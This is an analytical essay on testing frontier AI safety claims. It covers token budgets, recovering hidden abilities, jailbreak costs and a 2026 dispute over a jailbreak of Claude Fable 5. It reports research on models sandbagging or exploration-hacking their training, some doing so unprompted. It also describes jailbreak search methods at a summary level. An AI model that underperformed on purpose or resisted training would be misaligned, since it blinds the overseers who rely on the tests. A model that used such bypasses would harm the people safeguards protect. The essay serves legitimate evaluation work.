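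A fixed token limit hides the most worrying abilities first because they involve longer tasks, which need more tokens. AISI found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. If testers keep the same limit from year to year, they will probably miss more each time.

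An attacker could easily afford these budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The novice in the misuse safety case of Clymer and colleagues had up to $30,000. A developer that stops testing at 2.5 million tokens hasn't measured what the model can do with a budget that even that novice could afford.

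In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on two longer simulated attacks, one on a company network that takes 32 steps and one on an industrial control system that takes seven. Letting the models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps on the company network, and the best single attempt in the study completed 22.

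The industrial system was much harder. The newest models, from early 2026, averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past three. A developer might have reported that as inability. Within months, AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed the industrial attack in three of ten attempts and the company attack in six of ten. This improvement came from a better model, so the earlier result wasn't necessarily a failure of elicitation. But no earlier version of Mythos Preview had completed the industrial attack, so a developer needs to test the version it will release. Neither network had active defenders, and the models already had access when they started, so these results don't establish that a model could attack a well-defended company.

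### Where more computing made little difference

The best evidence that larger token budgets don't always help comes from HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak. The HealthBench tasks ask for clinical reasoning and give the model no tools, much like many tests of dangerous biological knowledge. If AISI is right, a small token budget is a less serious flaw in an inability claim about biology than in one about hacking. AISI also notes, citing METR's results, that gains at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

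However, the models hardly used the larger budget on HealthBench. In more than 99% of attempts, the testers' software stopped the model for giving several answers in a row with the same meaning. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the result may come from their software or their automated grader rather than from a limit on what the models know.

HealthBench scores rose when models could try several times. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if its best answer beat the median score. One long attempt succeeded 50% of the time. When they split the same budget between ten shorter attempts, at least one succeeded 78% of the time.

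As with repeated attempts at a jailbreak, this helps only a user who can recognise the best answer. The models often couldn't recognise it themselves. Without feedback, they tended to reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another model could pick out good answers on some benchmarks. A developer that tests a model on biology with a single attempt may therefore underestimate how much the model could help an expert, even if the estimate is about right for a novice.

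### Training that recovers hidden abilities

More tokens won't reveal an ability that a model has but doesn't use. Fine-tuning is supposed to bring out such abilities, and Clymer and colleagues' inability argument works only if it does so reliably. To check whether it does, researchers need models with hidden abilities whose full extent they already know.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

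A few good demonstrations were usually enough to recover most of the ability. Tasks with long answers, such as writing code, often needed only one. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject also tended to recover ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

Demonstrations from a weaker model, which were often wrong, worked much less well. The model being tested performed below its true ability no matter how many of them the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a test Anthropic reported in 2024, which looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

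Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, also often recovered the hidden ability, but only if the model sometimes succeeded at the start. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating a model that rarely found the right answer, so it produced too few correct answers to reward.

These findings make inability claims harder to support for the most dangerous tasks. Testers can easily write a sample solution to a coding problem, but few people could write good demonstrations of how to make a new weapon, and nobody could if the model's hidden ability exceeded that of human experts. In those cases testers must rely on reinforcement learning or poorer demonstrations, which worked least reliably.

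Password-locked models are also artificial. Their hidden ability may be easier to recover because a simple rule separates their good behaviour from their bad, and because the researchers specifically trained them to be good at the hidden task. In a small experiment with toy models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

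### Which methods work

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared methods of elicitation on password-locked models and on circuit-broken ones, whose internal signals they had also trained to change when the password was missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities in these tests, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

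Le and colleagues got a form of steering to work, recovering 94% to 101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models. On models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral and 44% for Gemma. But the method copies internal signals from the same model when the ability is not hidden, and for these models the researchers used the password to get those signals. A tester with the password could unlock the ability directly and would have little need for the method. The method also failed on circuit-broken models.

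Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* that fine-tuning can fail too. They compared several methods, including one of their own, on Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. Their method trains only the parts of a model whose activity changes most when it underperforms. The table gives each method's accuracy. "Instruct" models have been trained to follow instructions, unlike "base" models.

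| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training selected parts only | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

A tester who used only fine-tuning would have concluded that the password-locked instruct model did worse than random guessing among four options. Five examples in the prompt almost tripled its score. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning produced a score more than twice as high as the examples did.

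Fine-tuning may have performed poorly because it had too little training data. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main comparison, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. But testers of a real model don't know how many demonstrations will be enough. They should try several methods and base the inability claim on the highest score, since any one method may miss most of what a model can do.

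### Models built to underperform

A model that deliberately holds back could defeat a test even if the testers have ample resources. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied this with two opposing teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. It also gave some models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The blue team had 160 hours of staff time to identify the sandbagging models without training them, and then another 80 hours when training was allowed.

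In the first phase, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones of sandbagging. When training was allowed, it classified two correctly. One sandbagging model, Cedar, imitated a weaker model so well that the blue team found nothing suspicious in its answers. The team did suspect an honest model that really was weak.

Recovering the ability was much easier than detecting the deception. Training either sandbagging model on one correct demonstration from a test restored its full performance on that test. For one model, the researchers confirmed this only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to set up training for tasks that use tools.

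The same training raised some honest models' scores by 10 percentage points, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is less of a problem for claims about what a model cannot do, because testers should use the higher score whatever kept the earlier score low. The exception is when training teaches the model the answer, as in the noughts-and-crosses test, where a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

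Two less demanding methods were less useful. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered none of the sandbagging models' hidden ability. Removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove wrong answers, so helpful-only models may still underperform. Training on one test and measuring performance on another helped with Cedar, which underperformed widely, but not with the model that underperformed selectively. A developer worried about selective underperformance therefore needs demonstrations of the dangerous task itself, or something very close to it.

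Both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

### Resisting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is particularly vulnerable because the model learns from its own attempts. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can resist training by controlling what it tries. In the paper's training method, a model answers the same question several times. Training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, so it reinforces nothing if every answer gets the same score.

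Researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to underperform in different ways and then tried to recover the ability. One copy was trained to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. It still sometimes picked the right answer, so further training could reward those answers, and accuracy rose from 25% to more than 50%. Another copy usually picked the shortest answer. Its accuracy didn't improve at all, even though it followed this rule less reliably than the first copy followed its own.

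A third copy had a search tool and underperformed only when a tag marked the question as a test. During training it learned to search more often, and its accuracy improved normally on untagged questions but fell on tagged ones.

Fine-tuning on correct examples quickly undid the suppression. The model with the search tool recovered within ten training steps, and one that had hidden its coding ability recovered after about a hundred steps on examples from a smaller model. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that testers may not have complete correct examples for a task that is actually dangerous.

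The study's results also suggest that graded scores make reinforcement learning harder to resist. Training worked better on tasks such as writing programs that can pass some checks and fail others, because it is harder for a model to keep every attempt at the same low level. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning for gpt-oss, so the study is a reason to repeat those tests with good demonstrations, though it isn't evidence that gpt-oss was deliberately underperforming.

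### Do models hold back without being trained to?

All of these models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. There is much less evidence that models underperform on their own. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without being explicitly told to.

Jang and colleagues also tested unmodified leading models, varying how much they were told about their situation. When the models learned only that they were in training, they mostly answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid disclosing something harmful. When they were given much more help, including a strategy for underperforming, their accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

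In another test, twelve models could learn about their training from files that the researchers had left for them. An AI judge classified 18% of attempts as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23% when they contained the most. So some models held back without being told to, but the researchers had designed the situation to give them a motive. Many others reasoned about the training and then didn't act on it.

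The wrong answers that models gave out of caution may be a more immediate problem for inability claims. Testers can see that a model is withholding something when it refuses, but they may take a wrong answer to mean that it doesn't know the right one. Ordinary safety training could produce this behaviour, without any wish to deceive the testers or avoid being changed.

Leading models can often tell when they are being tested, but this isn't evidence that they deliberately underperform. Most findings about test awareness concern tests of conduct, where the worry is that a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. Awareness would undermine a claim of inability if it led the model to do worse on a test of skill. Because that could happen, developers have reason to use elicitation that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but not every sign of awareness is a reason to discard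 a low score.

### What an inability claim should report

A low score is hard to interpret unless readers know the test conditions. AISI wants testers to disclose their limits on tokens, steps, time and cost, so that readers can tell a weak model from an overly restricted test. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, testers have found only a lower bound on the model's ability.

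To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log<sub>10</sub> 2.

Growth in the success rate is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth below 1 counts as weak. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, growth is weak only if at most one of the 500 attempts first succeeds in the second half of the token budget. This standard is strict for a large set of tasks, but a small set can meet it by luck. With twelve tasks and 60 attempts, seeing no late successes is still compatible with a true late success rate of about 5%.

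The curve also has to level off under more than one method. The Qwen model that picked the shortest answer had a flat training curve too, even though it could do better than its answers showed.

The budget should include everything a likely attacker would have: enough tokens, repeated attempts, tools and feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points from a larger budget when they were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they weren't. A cyber test should include this feedback, since attackers usually get it too. Including it in a biology test would probably overstate the danger, because an attacker may need weeks to find out that an experiment has failed.

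The developer should also describe the training it tried, including how many demonstrations it used, who or what produced them, and how good they were. It could repeat the procedure on a password-locked copy of the model and report how much of the known ability it recovered. If the training can't recover an ability the developer deliberately hid, its failure to bring out an ability in the real model is weak evidence that the ability is missing. Success on the copy would make that evidence stronger but not conclusive, since real hidden abilities may be harder to bring out.

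Finally, the developer should report the margin between the model's score and the danger threshold in terms of what an attacker would have to spend to close it. If the score is y at a budget of B and rises by g points for each tenfold increase, it will reach a threshold T at a budget of

B × 10<sup>(T − y)/g</sup>,

assuming that the trend continues.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 18 points per tenfold increase. If the threshold were 50%, a developer could report a margin of 20 points. At that rate, an attacker could close the margin with about 13 times the budget, or 650 million tokens. AISI paid $10 on average for an attempt with a limit of 50 million, so this would cost roughly $130. If growth had slowed to 1 point per tenfold increase, closing the same margin would require 10<sup>20</sup>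 times the budget, and an attacker would need better tools or further training instead.

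## How much effort it takes to get past safeguards

To support a safeguard claim, testers have to measure how much work an attacker must do before the model gives dangerous help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing leading models. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

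### Hours of expert work

The time these attacks took varied widely. In two attacks seeking help with biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading model, while an expert attacking another model released six months later worked for more than 7 hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI puts the difference at about 40-fold and expects a novice would take far longer than its experts.

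Two unnamed models are too few to establish a trend, and biology is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. In a talk the same month, Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, gave figures that show how uneven progress has been.

| What differed | Easier to attack | Harder to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart) | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
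| Developer, recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Models with open weights were about 15 times easier to attack than closed ones, according to the summary of the talk. Developers also can't repair open-weight models after release.

The differences in effort come mainly from how much each company has invested in its defences. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies recalls that people once hoped smarter models would understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful help, but AISI hasn't seen evidence that this is the main reason resistance has improved.

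A model doesn't become much harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable, so a developer that has to give up an inability claim has to build defences separately. A good result for one company's model is also weak evidence that another company's model is well defended, or even that the same model will resist a different kind of request.

Davies admits that hours of work are a "pretty rough metric". They depend on the expert's skill and on which attacks are already public. The 10-minute attack was quick because somebody else had already done the hard part, so its time reflects both what attackers knew and how good the safeguards were. Past human effort may also be a poor guide to how hard future attacks will be, because in February 2026 AISI researchers reported that automated search had defeated two of the strongest deployed safeguard systems.

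### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort in dollars and names the models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on four leading models. They randomly combined 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 jailbreaks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

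| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Among 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical floor calculated from the failed attempts, and the true cost could be much higher.

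Expert guidance helped against both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini, it raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 2% to 46%. Someone choosing at random from the expert's list would need fewer than two tries on average to find a jailbreak that worked on Grok in at least one domain, and just over two for Gemini. The estimates of $58 and $278 are therefore too high for an attacker who already knows what tends to work.

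However, the expert did best against the same models and in the same domains where random search did best. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on existing weak points more effective but didn't uncover others.

Costs also varied by domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of getting past Grok 4.5's cybersecurity safeguards at $24. Safeguards can improve in one domain while staying weak in others. The expert's list included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

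In 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most about 1% of harmful requests in a test with jailbreaks the company had chosen. Grok 4.5 is a later model and FAR.AI used different requests, so the results don't contradict each other. But the 1% figure was a very poor guide to how well xAI's models would hold up against outsiders.

### What the prices leave out

The estimated prices cover only what developers charge for using their models. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts. An attacker starting from nothing would probably spend more than $58. The comparison between models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, and Timm and colleagues report that the ranking stays the same when the cost is calculated in other ways.

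The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which could make jailbreaking easier. Timm and colleagues designed it as a minimum standard, based on defences that some developers already use, so a model can pass and may still be vulnerable to other attacks. A model that fails lacks protection that some of its competitors have. The researchers didn't check whether the model's answers were accurate or how much those answers would help someone carry out an attack.

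Differences between models matter because an attacker can switch to one with weaker safeguards. If Grok 4.5 can give the same help as Claude Fable 5, strong safeguards on Fable 5 do little to reduce total risk. Strong safeguards matter most for abilities that only the best-defended models have. AISI similarly argues that safeguards that can't prevent all misuse can still delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving others time to prepare. But AISI also reported, citing outside data, that open models were only four to eight months behind closed ones, so the delay may be short.

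### Jailbreaks that the leaderboard missed

FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and found no universal jailbreak. But AISI's experts found one, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent.

The same has happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 August 2026, five days after FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got the model to help with cyberattacks, without saying how much work it had taken. So FAR.AI's zeros were correct for the attacks it tried, but they didn't rule out a universal jailbreak.

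The evidence on Claude Fable 5 is less clear. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three other models checked every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks, but more got through than the overall figures suggest. These isolated successes are less useful to someone building a weapon than a universal jailbreak would be, but even a reportedly narrow cyber jailbreak led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal in June.

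The public record of how much effort jailbreaks take is probably incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to find jailbreaks that get models to help with CBRN weapons, but Gleave points out that participants have to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Confidentiality hides failed attempts as well as successful ones. If fifty people each search for ten hours and find nothing, and another person then finds a jailbreak in ten hours, the search took 510 hours in total, but outsiders may hear only about the last ten.

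### GPT-6 Astra

The leaderboard's July results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time against Astra and more than 99% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly repeated attempts can succeed despite a high refusal rate.

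OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a test that accounts for repeated attempts. Automated attackers converse with the model and adjust to its answers. When the attackers get n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. Astra did better than earlier models, and the attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training. This test comes closer to supporting a safeguard claim because it shows how protection weakens as an attacker keeps trying.

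The system card's jailbreak tests cover the model without the filters that protect it in use, so they probably make attacks look easier than they are. But the fixed set of jailbreaks exaggerates the improvement over earlier models, because OpenAI had generated those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data, to reduce another source of bias.

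### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A cheap jailbreak is less dangerous if it makes the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions whose answers they could check. They made models treat ordinary biology and mathematics questions as forbidden, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of its original accuracy that the model loses:

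(original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

It counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

The loss of accuracy from jailbreaks ranged from almost nothing to 92%. One jailbreak cut the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on primary-school mathematics by 91%, from 94% to about 8%, while others left it nearly unchanged. Jailbreaks that got past refusals equally often could differ greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, which suggested that this loss might remain a safeguard in more powerful models.

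Newer evidence suggests the opposite. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how 28 jailbreaks affected Claude models' accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, chosen mainly to test biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length, and when jailbroken it still did better on all five sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

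Both findings may be right. Nikolić and colleagues compared models of different sizes from one older family, while Zhu and colleagues tested newer models and took most of their jailbreaks from experienced red-teamers. Zhu and colleagues may also have overstated how much ability an attacker could recover. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for an answer and reported the best, but an attacker without the correct answers couldn't easily tell which was best.

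Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's filters. Some of the complex ones did so more than half the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. The automated search that AISI reported in February largely avoids this loss. When Zhu and colleagues ran it against the filters on three Claude models, 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests got through, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy.

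Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that safety cases for leading models stop assuming that jailbreaks make a model much less capable. Anthropic itself had cited this loss of capability in support of its safeguards in 2025.

The loss may still matter in long projects. If someone needs ten correct answers and a jailbreak makes each one 7.7% less likely to be right, the chance of getting all ten right falls by 55%, assuming errors are independent and there are no second tries. With a 2% loss, the figure for the automated search on Opus 4.6, it falls by 18%. In a preliminary test on one task where the model acts as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. This suggests that multiple-choice questions may underestimate the loss in the long projects that developers worry about most.

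### Whether attacker effort is still "untested"

Testers have measured the effort it takes to get past the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it is very small. The original objection to safeguard claims, that they depend on an untested level of attacker effort, no longer applies to the leading models. The test results are evidence against any claim that these two models' safeguards would stop a determined novice, which is a more serious problem than a lack of testing.

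For the best-defended models, "untested" is fair only above a certain level of effort, which is still fairly low. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' misuse safety case has up to $30,000, about twice FAR.AI's floor. FAR.AI could raise the floor by testing more jailbreaks, since it rises in proportion to the number that fail. To reach $30,000, about 2,100 random jailbreaks would all have to fail, instead of 1,000. Even then, the floor would apply only to attackers who search as FAR.AI did.

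The safety case depends on how long a novice would take to get a series of useful answers while the developer bans accounts and repairs weaknesses, and these results don't include all the numbers needed to estimate that. AISI's published figures are for experts looking for one universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI's are for a random search with software that most novices don't have. Novices' lack of skill, bans and repairs would probably increase the estimated effort. Better attack methods would reduce it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

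Test results also go out of date. Clymer and colleagues want each estimate to hold for a month, but even that may be too long. FAR.AI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol date from the week of 13 July, and by 3 August Gleave was writing about a universal jailbreak for it.

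## Whether one jailbreak defeats a safeguard claim

A jailbreak found after release may mean that the developer's safeguard claim was false, or it may be a failure that the developer had already allowed for. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about which of these was the case, and two of Anthropic's models went offline for almost three weeks.

### The same model in two forms

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Only a small group of cyber defenders and companies responsible for critical software could use it. Anthropic then thought no existing safeguards were good enough, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

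On 9 June, less than three months later, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model in two forms. Selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and the public got Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has filters that divert suspicious requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

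Anthropic found that this diversion made Fable 5 perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post from the end of the dispute, describes Mythos 5's exceptional hacking skills and then states that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". This is a safeguard claim, though it is worded like an inability claim, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The inability claim here is about Opus 4.8, since when the filters work, a user gets no more help than Opus 4.8 can give.

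### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called government officials on the night of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

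Officials gave more than one reason for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, focused on the jailbreak. He said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort", the privacy association IAPP reported.

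Neither side was neutral, since Anthropic had a product to protect and the government had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

### The case that the safeguard claim had failed

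Critics of the release could cite Anthropic's own judgement that this level of ability was too dangerous for the public, which made the case for Fable 5 depend entirely on its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety argued that if people can easily get past those safeguards, Fable 5 could pose national security risks as large as those that prompt government intervention in other technologies. Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was hard to describe as anything but serious.

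An official also told Axios that the government had not acted against other companies' models, which people can jailbreak too, because those models had not passed the level of ability that Mythos set. The government therefore didn't consider them threats to national security.

The timing also seems to support the critics. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release. Amazon's researchers still found a way past them within three days.

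Before Anthropic released Fable 5, however, AISI had tested how much effort an attack would take. It needed only hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges, and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own report on the model for this finding. Anthropic therefore knew that experts could get past some of its safeguards quickly, but it released the model because no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

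Anthropic's safeguard claim allowed for failures of this kind. The company said it aimed to ensure that jailbreaks were either narrow or took a lot of resources to develop, and to monitor for and stop the ones that worked. A narrow jailbreak doesn't contradict that claim unless it gives an attacker dangerous help. It is still a warning, because a filter that is easy to bypass for one kind of request may also be easy to bypass for a more dangerous one.

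The government also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access, "rather than dismissing" it as isolated. The criticism matters because a safeguard claim usually depends on fixing jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic had a fix ready 18 days after the order, within the month that the misuse safety case of Clymer and colleagues allows. But it made that fix under government pressure and with the model offline, so the episode doesn't show how quickly it would have acted on its own.

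### The defence that weaker models could do the same

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all found them. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code.

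Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and reached a similar conclusion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the flaws were either already publicly known or planted by the researchers. Fable 5 repaired the flawed code, and the researchers then did several steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. In a TechCrunch interview quoted in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*, however, Moussouris called it "a guardrail bypass technique", but said that other models don't need it because they often answer the direct request. The second description is more accurate because the researchers did get past a safeguard, regardless of how useful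 the result was.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the letter's argument that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good". The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris notes that the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's paper. Anthropic also contradicts the letter by describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model.

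### Testing the defence

Anthropic's defence is itself a claim about ability, because it amounts to saying that a person using this jailbreak can't get more from Fable 5 than from weaker models. This is much narrower than a claim about what the underlying model can't do, which Anthropic had already given up making. But it needs the same kind of evidence, which is that someone has tried hard to get more out of the jailbreak and failed.

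Amazon's tasks were too easy to provide that evidence. If even Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit code, getting Mythos 5 to write it doesn't show whether the jailbreak unlocks all of Mythos 5's skill or very little of it. Anthropic's comparison therefore shows that Amazon didn't demonstrate any uplift, but not that the jailbreak couldn't provide any.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this objection in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, using the image of a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The bear has done no harm, but what matters is that it got out. Mowshowitz would often accept such an argument about AI safety, but thinks that in this case nothing went wrong, and proposes an experiment to settle the matter:

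1. Choose real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos found and could exploit, but that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not.
2. Ask someone who doesn't know where the flaw is to attack the software with Fable 5, using the reported jailbreak.
3. Have others try with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and compare the results.

If the person with Fable 5 does better, the jailbreak provides uplift. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes tests on the flaws in Amazon's report, but no test of this harder kind. Like any failed search, one person's failure would not be conclusive, but it would be much better evidence than success on easy tasks.

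There is reason to expect a small effect. Kahn explains that Mythos was notable because it could find several flaws and link them into a complete attack by itself. Someone who gets only repaired code still has to work out what was wrong and build the attack. But a repair can also show an attacker where the flaw was. If Fable 5 repaired a flaw that weaker models would have missed, the attacker would learn something those models couldn't provide.

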